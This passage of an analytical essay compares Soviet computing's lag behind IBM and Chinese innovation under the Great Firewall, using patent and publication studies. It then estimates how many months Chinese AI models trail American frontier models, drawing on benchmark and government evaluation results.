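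Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) describes how officials slowed the wider reform with reviews, revisions and reorganisations until it stopped. Without the reform, the network had no clear purpose. According to Gerovitch's article *InterNyet* (2008), a deeper problem was that the reformers hoped to change the government with "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined".

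Besides rivalry, the project faced a shortage of computers, so even a determined government would have had little to connect. The institute responsible for planning the system was founded in 1963 but didn't get its first computer until 1967, and had to install it in a local high school. Its first network linked only two machines. In 1968 all of Lithuania had nine computers, and organisations that owned one seldom shared it.

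The comparison with ARPANET is also a little unfair, because ARPANET connected research computers, while OGAS was supposed to help run an economy. No Western country built a network that did that either. Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* credits the American network to well-managed state subsidies and collaboration, which is a useful corrective to the idea that markets built it. The failure of OGAS is good evidence that ministries could stop a project that threatened them, but it doesn't show how many years their rivalry added to the lag in chips or disks.

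Later figures on computerised management systems fit the same explanation. Between 1971–75 and 1981–85, new systems for managing enterprises fell from 838 to 296, and those for ministries from 168 to 60. New systems for controlling technical processes rose from 564 to 2,611. In a report on Soviet factory automation, the CIA expected managers to resist tightly integrated systems because they leave "little room for error or obfuscation". A system that controls a furnace threatens a manager less than one that reports the factory's true stocks. But it is also easier to build, and the experts at the 1986 conference attributed the shift to the difficulty of large systems.

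The network proposals also show that foreign estimates can be wrong. In the 1960s, CIA analysts mistook Soviet scientists' enthusiasm for government policy and identified 350 computer centres that might become nodes of a national network. Most had a single computer and no connection to other centres.

### More contact, same lag

The Soviet lag did not shrink as contact with foreign computing increased, as it should have if isolation had been the main cause. Goodman judged that a massive transfer of foreign technology had made the Soviet computer industry less isolated in the 1970s than in the 1960s, though its foreign contacts remained narrow. But the second generation of the Unified System was as far behind IBM as the first, after its engineers had spent a decade working with IBM's designs.

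This evidence is only suggestive, because other things also changed. Computers became harder to copy, and more contact may have kept the lag from growing further. The Soviets had also chosen to follow IBM, so they had to wait for each new IBM product.

A memory factory in Yerevan provides a cleaner test. A Japanese company built it to make plated-wire memory, which stores data on magnetically coated wires. The company supplied enough documentation for Soviet engineers to build copies of the plant, and handed the factory over in December 1976. Its rated output was 120 million bits a year, more than at the company's plants in Japan. In the first 18 months it produced fewer than 8 million bits, less than 5% of its rated output for that period. The CIA report attributes the shortfall to poor-quality Soviet metals, not to the Japanese equipment.

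In this case the Soviet Union had the machines and the written instructions, so neither the embargo nor missing documents can explain the result. Toshiba's help with East German memory chips in the 1980s had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish an average, and new factories often start slowly. The Japanese engineers may also have taken some know-how home with them. Still, this is the strongest evidence that opening a channel would not have been enough if suppliers, incentives and quality control had stayed the same.

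The Yerevan purchase may also have been a small failure of information, since the Japanese company stopped making plated-wire memory the year it delivered the plant. But this kind of memory withstands radiation and keeps its data without power, so the Soviet military had reasons to want it after commercial customers no longer did.

### What open countries and better-connected allies achieved

Western Europe's engineers were not isolated from American ones, yet Western Europe also trailed the United States in computers per person. The January 1970 census of computers implies about 300 per million people in the United States, 70 in Western Europe and 23 in the Soviet Union, using rounded populations of 205, 350 and 240 million. The United States had about 13 times as many per person as the Soviet Union, but also more than four times as many as Western Europe.

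If an open Soviet Union had done as well as Western Europe, it would have had about three times as many computers as it did. That factor of three reflects the combined effects of isolation, the embargo, planning and lower incomes, so isolation alone probably accounts for much less. The remaining factor of four reflects the unusual strength of the United States. This comparison gives a rough upper limit on isolation's effect, but can't separate it from the other differences between the two halves of Europe.

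Goodman considered Japanese companies the most successful makers of IBM-compatible computers. They could learn from American firms more freely than Soviet engineers could. They also had a commercial reason to make good compatible machines, because IBM's customers could switch to them without rewriting their programs. Soviet factories had no such customers to win. American firms dominated the integrated circuit market in the early 1970s, but by the mid-1980s Japanese firms had 42% of sales outside the communist world and American firms had 39%.

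East Germany and Hungary may be more informative because they combined closer Western contact with a planned economy. East Germany's computers were better made, and Hungary led in some software and peripherals, as we would expect if contact helped. But East Germany also began with a stronger industrial tradition, and both countries were smaller, which may have made their projects easier to coordinate. The comparison therefore suggests that contact helped, but doesn't show how much. The benefit seems to have been limited, since even contact and espionage together did not bring East Germany close to West Germany in computing.

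### Why mathematics did well

Soviet mathematicians were as isolated as Soviet computer engineers but did far better. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), describe how the state opened letters to and from abroad and required special permission to publish in foreign journals. In 1936, a political campaign attacked the mathematician Nikolai Luzin for saving his best results for foreign journals. Soviet mathematicians then published almost exclusively in Russian, but their work remained among the best in the world.

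Isolation seems to have changed what Soviet mathematicians worked on more than how good they were. From 1984 to 1989, they published about one paper for every three by American mathematicians. In integral equations, however, they published 1.4 papers for every American one, about four times the overall ratio. In statistics they published only 0.06 for every American one, less than a fifth of the overall ratio.

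Borjas and Doran trace much of this to where a few exceptional people happened to work. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that attracted Vladimir Arnold and other talented students, and the fields they chose were still unusually large there in the 1980s. The United States had founders in topology whose work nobody in the Soviet Union matched. In a more open world, students could have taken these specialities abroad. An isolated country depends more on luck, because a field with no founder at home may stay weak for decades. American experts described Soviet algebraic geometry as very weak in 1961, and it was still weak in the 1980s.

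Some differences had causes other than isolation. The Soviet state spent less than the United States on fields that needed equipment, so Soviet computer science was small. Lawrence Shepp, a Bell Labs mathematician who knew Soviet colleagues, told Borjas and Doran that statistics was politically dangerous in the Soviet Union because it required working with sensitive data.

Early Soviet work on machine learning fits this pattern. In the late 1960s Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, working in Moscow, asked when a rule learned from examples can be trusted on new cases. Their answer depends on the learner's flexibility, which they measured as the largest number of cases, *d*, that the available rules can sort into two classes in every possible way. With *n* examples, the difference between the error rates on the examples and on new cases shrinks roughly in proportion to √(*d*/*n*), so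 four times as many examples halve it. The work required almost no computing and became one of the foundations of learning theory worldwide.

Chess is a less convincing example of success without equipment. The Soviet program Kaissa won the first world computer chess championship in 1974, and its programmers had excellent ideas, but it ran on an imported British computer that most of their colleagues lacked. The machine belonged to the System 4 family, which Rameev had wanted to copy.

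Military technology varied in a similar way. A US intelligence estimate, released in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put the Soviet Union about five years behind the West overall, but ahead of everyone in a few fields, including chemical warfare, and up to 15 years behind in some areas of computing. The country's isolation applied to all these fields, so it can't by itself explain why computing did so much worse. Computing needed mass production and many demanding customers, while the state could organise a weapons project by decree. But Western governments kept much of their own weapons research secret, so an isolated country missed less open knowledge in those fields.

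When the Soviet Union collapsed, over 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, many to the United States. Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians whose specialities overlapped heavily with Soviet ones to other American mathematicians. After 1992 the first group published less and produced fewer outstanding papers, apparently because they competed with the newcomers for jobs, journal space and attention. The newcomers' output roughly filled the gap, and there was no sign that they greatly increased the total.

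This is good causal evidence of how the opening affected the American side. It also confirms that the two communities had grown apart, since otherwise the shock would not have differed so much between fields. But it doesn't measure how much isolation had harmed the Soviet mathematicians, and a study of competition for university jobs is weak evidence on whether foreign contact would have improved Soviet disk drives.

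### How many years to blame on isolation

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of lost information on Soviet computers as neatly as the First World War study does for scientific papers, but they can narrow the range of possible effects. Soviet mainframes trailed IBM's by seven to eight years. RCA needed just under two years to bring out a machine with IBM's architecture, so even a capable, well-connected company would have had some lag. That leaves five or six years for isolation, the embargo, planning, weak demand and rivalry between ministries to explain together.

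The CIA allowed one to four years for reproducing a microprocessor, which is a rough guide to how much of the lag came from isolation. The top of that range is probably too high, because some of the time went on adapting the design to weaker Soviet factories, which would have been necessary even with a licence. But mainframes had many more parts to copy. One to three years seems reasonable, or 13% to 40% of a lag of seven and a half years, though this is a judgment and not a measurement. The share would be larger if isolation also included secrecy between Soviet organisations, or the loss of machines that Soviet engineers could have studied without the embargo.

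Giving isolation a fixed share of the lag can also mislead, because the causes interacted. Suppose open borders alone would have cut the lag by one year, economic reform alone by three, and both together by six. The extra two years could not be credited to either change alone, since better factories would have made more use of foreign knowledge. Isolation would explain one year of the lag in an unreformed economy and three in a reformed one.

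Closing the remaining channels would probably have hurt the Soviet Union more than opening them further would have helped it. The experts at the 1986 conference blamed the lag mainly on an economic system that failed to reward innovation. But they also thought the Soviet Union would fall far short of its targets if it had to rely on its own resources, because its computers, chips and system software depended heavily on Western work.

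## What the Great Firewall did to Chinese inventors and internet companies

Soviet engineers lost several channels for foreign information at once, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered. China's loss of Google comes closer to isolating the effect of one channel, online search. Chinese researchers could still open most foreign journals and databases, but they had lost their best tool for searching them. Three studies found that companies, inventors or scientists did worse afterwards. The blocking also protected Chinese internet companies from American rivals, and some of those companies later put their money, data and engineers into AI. Both effects are probably real, but the harm is easier to show than the benefit.

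### What the firewall blocks and what it lets through

Before a computer can open a website, it must look up the site's numerical address. The Great Firewall monitors these requests at or near the points where Chinese networks connect to foreign ones, and returns false addresses for banned sites. *Mind the IP Gap* (2025) dates the first documented false addresses to 2002. The firewall also blocks some addresses outright, inspects the site names that browsers send when they open a connection, and checks for traffic that resembles that of tools for getting around it. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) reports that one monitoring project found about 138,700 base domains, meaning the most general forms of web names that trigger blocking.

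China blocked YouTube, Facebook and Twitter in 2009 and Microsoft's OneDrive in 2014, according to *Censorship as a Non-Tariff Barrier to Trade*, Cory's (2020) Senate testimony for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that campaigns on technology policy. Most scientific and technical sites stayed open, though not all. The Taipei Times (2014) reported that a Peking University professor couldn't submit a reference for a student applying to an American university because China had blocked that university's website.

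The firewall, then, mostly makes technical knowledge harder to reach rather than blocking it. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) uses the political scientist Margaret Roberts's term "friction" for censorship that makes information slower or more expensive to reach without forbidding it. Such friction is a small obstacle for someone who already knows which paper to open, but a much larger one for someone who doesn't yet know that the paper exists.

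### What it costs to get round the firewall

People who want to visit a blocked site usually use a virtual private network (VPN) or a similar service, which hides the site from the censor. This costs little. Habib, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China*, surveyed 1,667 people who regularly get past the firewall. More than half subscribed to commercial services known as "airports". Those who used only airports paid a median of $2.80 a month, compared with $4.60 for people who ran their own servers.

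Reliability is a bigger problem than price. When Habib and colleagues asked what mattered in choosing a tool, 64% of respondents named stability, 41% speed and 37% cost. The survey recruited through online communities devoted to evading censorship, so its respondents are probably better at it than most scientists. Airports are often fast, but the authorities frequently shut them down. Batke and Edelson (2026) write in *Behind the Great Firewall* that a government crackdown in recent years has made VPNs harder for average users to get.

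Access was worse when Google left. *Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation* (Hussinger and Palladini, 2024) cites a 2015 survey of 371 staff and students at Tsinghua University in Beijing, one of the country's best. Only 26% said they could regularly get past the firewall with a VPN, and none of the common methods worked well. There was also some legal risk, with fines starting at 100 yuan and one man sentenced to five years in prison for running a VPN service.

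Blocking more sites doesn't always isolate people more. When China blocked Instagram in 2014, many users started using VPNs and then discovered other banned sites, an effect that Karpa and colleagues describe as a gateway. Researchers also seem willing to get around bans to use tools they value. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) found that scientists used ChatGPT more in countries where it is prohibited, though they may have needed more help writing in English.

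### How China lost Google

Google opened a censored Chinese search engine in 2006, and researchers came to depend on it. Just before Google left, the journal *Nature* surveyed almost 800 Chinese scientists, and more than 80% said they used Google to find academic papers.

In January 2010, after a major cyberattack from China, Google announced that it would stop censoring its search results. In March it closed its mainland site and sent users to its servers in Hong Kong. The Chinese government blocked the Hong Kong search site a week later, and Google stopped redirecting users there on 30 June. Mainland users therefore first lost Google's local site because the company refused to follow Chinese rules, and the government's block then made it hard for them to use the Hong Kong site instead.

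The date of the final cutoff is less clear. Zheng and Wang (2020) write in *Shadow of the great firewall* that millions of people in China suddenly lost Google on 1 June 2014, so they can't all have lost it in 2010. Access probably became much worse in 2010 and nearly ended in 2014.

Baidu, the largest Chinese search engine, was a poor replacement for Google in technical work. It ranked Chinese pages above foreign ones, and a Baidu spokesman told the Taipei Times that the company concentrated on Chinese-language sites because most of its customers spoke Chinese. In *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation*, Kong, Lin and colleagues (2022) searched for an American patent number on both engines. Google returned pages about the patent, while Baidu returned a parcel-tracking number once and a currency conversion another time. Microsoft's Bing was still available and had a niche in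 English-language searches, but it had only 2% of the market in late 2018.

### Three estimates of the damage

All three studies use difference-in-differences, but they follow different people and choose different comparison groups.

| Study | Who lost Google | Comparison group | Estimated loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kong and colleagues | Chinese companies that had cited foreign patents | Chinese companies that had not | about 29% of patents and 38% of citations |
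| Zheng and Wang | Inventors in China who filed US patents | Similar patents from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore | about 8% of an invention's economic value |
| Hussinger and Palladini | 1,141 economists at mainland universities | 1,004 economists in Hong Kong and Taiwan | 28% of publications and 30% of citations |

In their study of companies, Kong and colleagues assume that those with a record of citing foreign patents needed Google more than the others did. The estimates in the table cover 4,146 company-years and come from a check that uses 2012 as the dividing year. They allow for anything that affected a whole industry or province in a given year. The researchers used the logarithm of one plus the number of patents, so the percentages are only approximate for companies with few patents. Citations per patent also fell, by roughly 14%, so the companies seem to have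 produced fewer and weaker patents.

Zheng and Wang argue that people tend to look for solutions close to what they already know, and that Google helped inventors find and understand unfamiliar work. After China blocked Google in 2014, inventors there drew less than matched inventors nearby on technologies and ideas far from their own. The 8% fall in value came to about $57,000 per invention, which implies that an average invention was worth around $710,000.

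Hussinger and Palladini chose economists because they publish mostly in journals and need almost no equipment, so a shortage of laboratory supplies couldn't explain a fall in output. They followed papers in English-language journals from 2007 to 2017 and divided the credit for each paper among its co-authors. Before 2010, the mainland economists' output had moved in parallel with the comparison group's. Afterwards, the mainland economists also cited fewer recent papers and more old ones relative to the comparison group, as we would expect if they were having trouble finding new work.

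### How far to trust the numbers

The direction of the effect seems fairly reliable, because three different comparisons agree on it. The larger estimates probably overstate it.

One reason for doubt is the timing. The economists' output fell in 2011, the first full year after Google's withdrawal, and then gradually recovered. But journals take six to eighteen months on average to accept an economics paper, so many papers published in 2011 must have been written before June 2010. Hussinger and Palladini suggest that authors had trouble answering referees' late requests for wider reading. That could have delayed some papers, but it seems unlikely to have stopped a quarter of them. Some other change in mainland universities may have contributed, although they found no major policy change that would explain the drop.

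The time lost in searching also seems too small to explain a 28% loss. Sarah Zheng's article *VPN crackdown an 'unthinkable' trial by firewall for China's research world* quotes a biologist at Tsinghua who used Google "every 10 minutes", or 48 times in an eight-hour day. If each search took a minute longer without Google, the biologist would lose 48 minutes, or 10% of the day. A 28% loss would require almost three extra minutes per search. Most of the damage would therefore have to come from work that researchers never found, which is plausible but can't be checked by counting minutes.

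In the estimates for companies, some of the later fall could be a return to normal after unusually good years, because a company had to be patenting already to have cited foreign patents. Chinese patenting also grew very fast in this period, so a relative fall of 29% could mean that the affected companies' patenting grew more slowly than the comparison group's, not that it shrank. Like any comparison within one country, this one also misses harm that fell on both groups.

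The 8% estimate is the most useful of the three for forecasting because it is based on inventors, uses comparison groups outside China and follows a sudden, nearly complete block. It may still understate Google's value, since some inventors had already stopped using Google by 2014. It also measures only the loss of one company's services. China had been filtering the internet for years by then, and none of the studies compares the country with a China that had no firewall.

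Some evidence suggests that the internet could carry a good deal of foreign technology into China even with the firewall in place. In *Internet Access and U.S.–China Innovation Competition*, Hoberg, Li and Phillips (2020) found that Chinese companies patented more as internet access spread, and that their new patents often cited those of American firms.

### Who lost most, and who had other channels

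Personal contacts seem to have made up for part of the loss. In Zheng and Wang's study, inventors with larger networks of collaborators suffered less. Mainland economists with foreign co-authors lost 20% of their publications and 22% of their citations, less than the average for the whole group. If economists with and without foreign co-authors had otherwise published at the same rate, those without must have lost roughly 45%.

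That contrast is probably overstated. Hussinger and Palladini counted economists as having foreign co-authors if they had one at any time in the study, including after Google left. An economist who did well after 2010 was more likely to attract a foreign co-author, so success may explain some of the collaboration. The result still agrees with the evidence from the US Entity List, where the Chinese companies harmed were those that had lost American collaborators.

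The losses were larger for companies with fewer alternative sources of foreign information and in industries where foreign technology dominated. They were also larger in fields close to science, where, according to Zheng and Wang, search engines are especially useful for finding and applying research.

Publications fell by 39.5% among the quarter of mainland economists whose earlier papers had been cited most, and by 20% among the least-cited quarter. This fits the finding from the First World War that access to the best foreign work matters most, since the strongest researchers are presumably the ones who use it. Publications fell about as much at China's elite universities as elsewhere, although some people had expected these universities to get official permission to use VPNs.

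The studies disagree about the effect of local filtering, which some provinces add to the national firewall. Kong and colleagues found that companies in those places lost more, but Hussinger and Palladini found no difference for economists. Independent inventors seem to have lost much less than companies, with only about 2% fewer patents. That figure is hard to interpret because someone who files one patent every few years can't file many fewer. Independent inventors' chance of filing any patent in a given year dropped by 4.3 percentage points, which could be a large share of an already low rate.

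### How blocking sheltered Chinese companies

Baidu, the online retailer Alibaba, and Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, grew up while China restricted some of their American rivals. They earned money, hired engineers and collected data on hundreds of millions of people, all of which they could later use for AI. According to Cory, the exclusion was especially valuable because it came when Chinese consumers were choosing their first online services.

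Cory estimates that Google lost $32.5 billion of search revenue from 2013 to 2019, or about $4.6 billion a year. ITIF published this figure while arguing for American companies' access to foreign markets, so it can't be treated as a neutral measurement. The estimate depends on the share of the Chinese market that Google would have won, and halving that assumed share halves the loss. Google's loss also doesn't equal Baidu's gain, because other Chinese search engines could win Google's former users too.

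Market shares suggest that Baidu's gain was limited. At the end of 2009 Baidu had 58% of the Chinese search market and Google had 40%, and by December 2018 Baidu had about 70%. If the two sets of figures are comparable, Baidu gained about 12 percentage points, less than a third of the share Google had held.

Baidu gained its early lead while China was interfering with foreign search engines. China temporarily blocked Google in 2002 and slowed it for long periods. In 2007 it redirected requests for Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine to Baidu. Nobody knows what Baidu's share would have been in 2009 if users had been able to reach Google reliably.

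The firewall helped Alibaba and Tencent less than it helped Baidu. China never blocked Amazon's Chinese marketplace, which Cory concedes closed in 2019 because its market share was small. China blocked Facebook in 2009, which helped Tencent, but it didn't block WhatsApp until September 2017, when Tencent's WeChat already dominated Chinese messaging.

Alibaba had some protection from foreign competition in cloud computing (renting out computers over the internet), which is the closest of these businesses to AI. That protection came mainly from licensing rules and limits on foreign ownership. A government could keep such rules and still let its engineers read anything they liked, so it could get the benefits of a protected market without information isolation.

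### Was protection the reason they succeeded?

Chinese internet companies had protection from foreign rivals, but they also had a huge market, state support and intense competition with one another, any of which could have made them strong. Isolating the effect of protection would require comparing similar Chinese industries with and without foreign rivals, or similar countries with and without a firewall. No other country is similar enough to China for the second comparison, but a few cases provide some evidence.

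South Korea's Naver and Russia's Yandex both became major search engines even though people there could use Google. So a local company doesn't need a firewall to do well in search, at least when it handles the local language better. Chinese users might have preferred Chinese services even without the firewall. *Does the Great Firewall really isolate the Chinese?* (2013) considers both culture and blocking as explanations for which websites people in China visit.

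China's size also matters. A search engine costs about as much to develop for ten million users as for several hundred million, so a company with a large home market can spend far more on engineering. Blocking foreign competitors leaves more of the market to local companies, but a small country that blocked Google would not produce a company like Baidu.

The effects of state support are harder to separate from those of the firewall, because the government that blocked foreign services also helped Chinese companies directly. Karpa and colleagues argue that the state gave technology companies data from public surveillance, which worked like a subsidy for AI research. Such data would help companies that build facial recognition software more than those that build language models, which learn mainly from text. In 2021 they expected the AI race to favour the United States if progress required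 new ideas, and China if it required larger datasets.

The closest causal evidence that being cut off from foreign companies can strengthen local ones comes from the 2007 American export controls. Affected Chinese firms raised their research spending, patented more and increased their number of active inventors by 30.4%, according to Liu and colleagues. They also filed 41.6% more patents on topics unrelated to the restricted products, so they were doing more than copying what they could no longer buy. This evidence may not apply to Baidu, because those firms urgently needed to replace a lost supplier, while Baidu had lost a rival, which might just as easily have reduced the pressure on it to improve.

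Domestic competition probably kept sheltered companies from becoming too complacent. The firewall excluded foreign companies, but Chinese ones still had to compete for users who could switch at any time. Soviet computer factories were also protected from foreign competition, but their customers couldn't switch to another supplier. Private companies also became the largest source of Chinese patents, with about 40% of applications by the late 2010s, according to *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation* (Boeing, Brandt and colleagues, 2025).

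The firewall also made information harder to get for the companies it sheltered, since their own engineers were behind it. The head of a Chinese network for entrepreneurs and investors told Quartz, in *How internet censorship is curbing innovation in China*, that founders didn't know enough about the latest trends, partly because the country was closed. In a survey reported by Fierce Pharma in *China's Great Firewall flummoxes European businesses, and others*, more than half the European companies said that blocked websites had hurt their productivity and research. The people complaining have an interest in fewer restrictions, but their complaints agree with the studies of Google.

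On this evidence, protection from foreign rivals seems to have helped Baidu, and to have helped Tencent and Alibaba less. It probably would not have been enough without the large market and local competition. There is no estimate of the benefit that can be compared with an 8% loss in the value of inventions, so a forecaster can't subtract one from the other.

### How weaker patents fit with a strong technology sector

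The studies of Google measure how Chinese inventors did compared with others, or with what they would otherwise have done. They don't imply that Chinese technology got worse. The total value of a country's inventions is their number multiplied by their average value:

total value = number of inventions × average value

If the average falls by 8%, the country needs only about 8.7% more inventions to keep the total the same (1 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 1.087). The number of inventions in China was growing much faster than that.

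Chinese patents more broadly show the same pattern. Boeing and colleagues used a language model to compare the texts of invention patents filed in China from 1985 to 2019 and estimate how much each one had influenced its field. The average influence of important patents fell steadily, partly because there were so many more of them. A typical patent in 2005 had about 100 others from the same year in its technology class, and a typical patent in 2019 had about 700. The number of breakthrough patents continued to rise, but its growth slowed from 15–20% a year around 2000 to roughly 4–7%.

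This slowdown began in the mid-2000s, well before Google left, so it shouldn't be blamed on the firewall. Boeing and colleagues note that innovativeness has also been declining in other countries, and they don't claim to know the cause in China.

Their data also provide a rough check on whether losing Google turned Chinese inventors inward. In 2000 about 30% of Chinese patents mattered more to the direction of Chinese innovation than American patents did. The share rose to almost 60% by 2010, then stayed about the same until 2019. If losing Google had made a large difference across the whole economy, we might expect the share to have kept rising after 2010. The share might have fallen without the block, so the plateau doesn't contradict Zheng and Wang, but it suggests that the turn towards domestic knowledge had mostly other causes.

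Because of the firewall, companies and inventors in many industries lost a way to find foreign work, while a small number of internet companies benefited from a sheltered market. A firewall can therefore make a country's chemistry patents somewhat worse and also leave it with richer companies that can afford to train AI models.

### Why neither effect predicts frontier AI

The 8% loss is a poor guide to how far Chinese AI lags, because the value of an average patent doesn't measure how quickly a country's best laboratory improves. If Chinese AI had advanced 8% more slowly than it otherwise would have since June 2014, it would have lost about one month a year, or 11 months by early 2026. But the best open-weight model, which was Chinese, trailed the frontier by only about six or seven months then. So a handicap of this size can't have simply accumulated, probably because followers can copy.

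Frontier AI also depends on a few teams that differ from the average inventor. They can easily afford a VPN and usually know which foreign papers to look for. Their connections probably matter more than their talent, given how badly China's most-cited economists did. In a small sample of economists who had published in the top journals, all with foreign co-authors, Hussinger and Palladini found no loss from Google's departure. With only about 300 observations, the study could have missed a moderate loss, but the pattern suggests that a forecaster should ask how well connected a country's leading AI researchers are before asking how many websites it blocks.

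The shelter argument is no better as a predictor. Baidu gained most directly from Google's absence, but some of the strongest Chinese models come from young companies such as Moonshot, which never had a sheltered search engine or marketplace. These companies may have benefited indirectly, by hiring engineers from the older companies or taking their investment. But profits from a protected market pay for frontier AI only if a company spends them on it and can get enough chips, which the firewall doesn't help with.

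## How Chinese AI developers keep close to the American frontier

Since 2023 the best Chinese AI models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, whereas Soviet mainframes trailed IBM's by seven or eight years. Chinese developers work behind the Great Firewall, but they still have access to most of the information channels that matter to a frontier laboratory. They can read foreign papers, download foreign models and, with some effort, train their own models on the outputs of competing American ones. American companies are now trying to prevent the use of their models' outputs for training, while the US government restricts access to chips.

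### How far behind Chinese models are

The seven-month average comes from Epoch AI, which compared American and Chinese models on the ECI with data up to December 2025. Every model at the frontier in those three years was American. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months, partly because it depends on which country has just released a model. In July 2025, for example, a new Qwen3 model from Alibaba scored 145.3, between a Google model from March and OpenAI's o3 from April, so it was three to four months behind. The models that Moonshot and another Chinese company, DeepSeek, released in November and December scored no higher than Qwen3, a level that American models had reached about eight months earlier.

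The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also found a lag of about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results had put the model level with American ones only two months old. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public. On three mathematics competitions the model scored 96% or 97%, almost as high as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 44% on CAISI's private programming test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%, and 46% on a mostly private test of abstract reasoning, where GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

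Practice on public tests probably explains some of this difference, but the mathematics scores were also too close to 100% to show a large gap. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 on CAISI's combined scale, which means it would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving.

Other estimates give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. According to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese model in March 2026, or about 40 points out of 1,503. The scores appear to be ratings like those in chess, where only the difference between two players matters. A 40-point lead means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave that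 56% unchanged but cut the percentage lead to 1.6%, so the percentage can't be converted into months.

The same caution applies to later percentages. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, and the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. Yet the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that on 8 December the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, 28% below the leader's 65. The same article puts the gap in January at only 4 points.

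The gap widened partly because a new version of the index gives more weight to private questions and complex tasks. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in just over a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, shows how far results for one model can differ. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that it had beaten the leading American models in a ranking of web-page coding. A week later, the British and American government testing centres published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. On another test, the best American models gained the most serious kind of control over the target software in about 20 of 41 tasks,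 while Kimi K3 did so in none.

Its successor did better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's October model matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. The British institute had estimated that open-weight models lagged in cyberattack skills by 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months by July 2026. It thinks the lag has stayed about the same since then.

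On broad measures of capability, a lag of five to eight months seems a reasonable estimate for most of 2026. The December scores suggest that the lag may be growing, but a few weeks of scores from one index can't establish a trend.

All these estimates compare models that companies have announced or released, so they understate the lag if American developers hold models back for longer than Chinese ones do. scaling01 gives the example of Anthropic, whose staff could use Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, although the company didn't release Fable 5, a model of about the same capability, until 9 June. A Chinese model that matched Fable 5 would therefore be about three and a half months further behind Anthropic's internal models than behind its public ones. The extra lag may be smaller, because the February version may not have been finished and Chinese companies also test models before release.

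### Papers, open models and people

Modern language models are all based on a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and Chinese laboratories have since published important methods of their own. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites two from DeepSeek, one that saves memory and one that reduces the computation needed for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. But American laboratories read the Chinese papers too, so open publication favours the follower less than it might seem to.

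Developers who follow others' published papers also still have to run most of the experiments themselves. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.AI (Zhipu AI) use much more compute on experiments than on final training, according to Epoch AI.

Foreign open-weight models now matter less to leading Chinese developers than they might to developers elsewhere, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. OpenAI's open-weight model of August 2025 scored 139.6 on the ECI, nearly six points below the model Alibaba had released the month before. Chinese developers can learn from each other's published models, so a foreign ban on their downloading open-weight models from abroad would probably do the leading developers little harm.

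It is harder to estimate how much researchers who trained abroad contribute. They can bring home know-how that no paper contains, and tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, count them among the American sources of Chinese capability. But Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Pay is probably one reason. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

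The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Caixin Global, which cites the Stanford index. If Chinese researchers are part of that decline, China is keeping more of its talent now but will have fewer people returning later with American experience.

### How long it takes to reproduce a frontier result

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept the method secret. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, four months after the preview and about six weeks after the full version of o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 used about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is little more than a guess.

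Much of the useful information may have been the news that the approach worked. Once OpenAI showed that a model could improve by reasoning at length, other companies knew which experiments were worth funding. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners managed after one had shown it was possible. Such news reaches other countries within a day, and firewalls and export rules are unlikely to stop it.

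Other cases took between four and eight months:

| Frontier result | Follower | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein shapes | a small academic team, which came close to reproducing it | within 7 months |
| o1 preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Claude Mythos 5 on three cyber tests, June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | about 4 months |

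In the AlphaFold 2 and o1 cases, the followers reproduced a method, whereas DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the same level in tests, perhaps by other means. Quick reproductions attract more attention than slow or failed ones, so the table probably makes copying look faster than it usually is.

Even perfect information would not eliminate the lag. Epoch AI points out that a company would still have to train a model, which might take three months, even if it understood a new method on the day of its release. If so, a lack of information can explain at most about five months of an eight-month lag, and a shortage of compute must explain some of those five.

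### What distillation transfers

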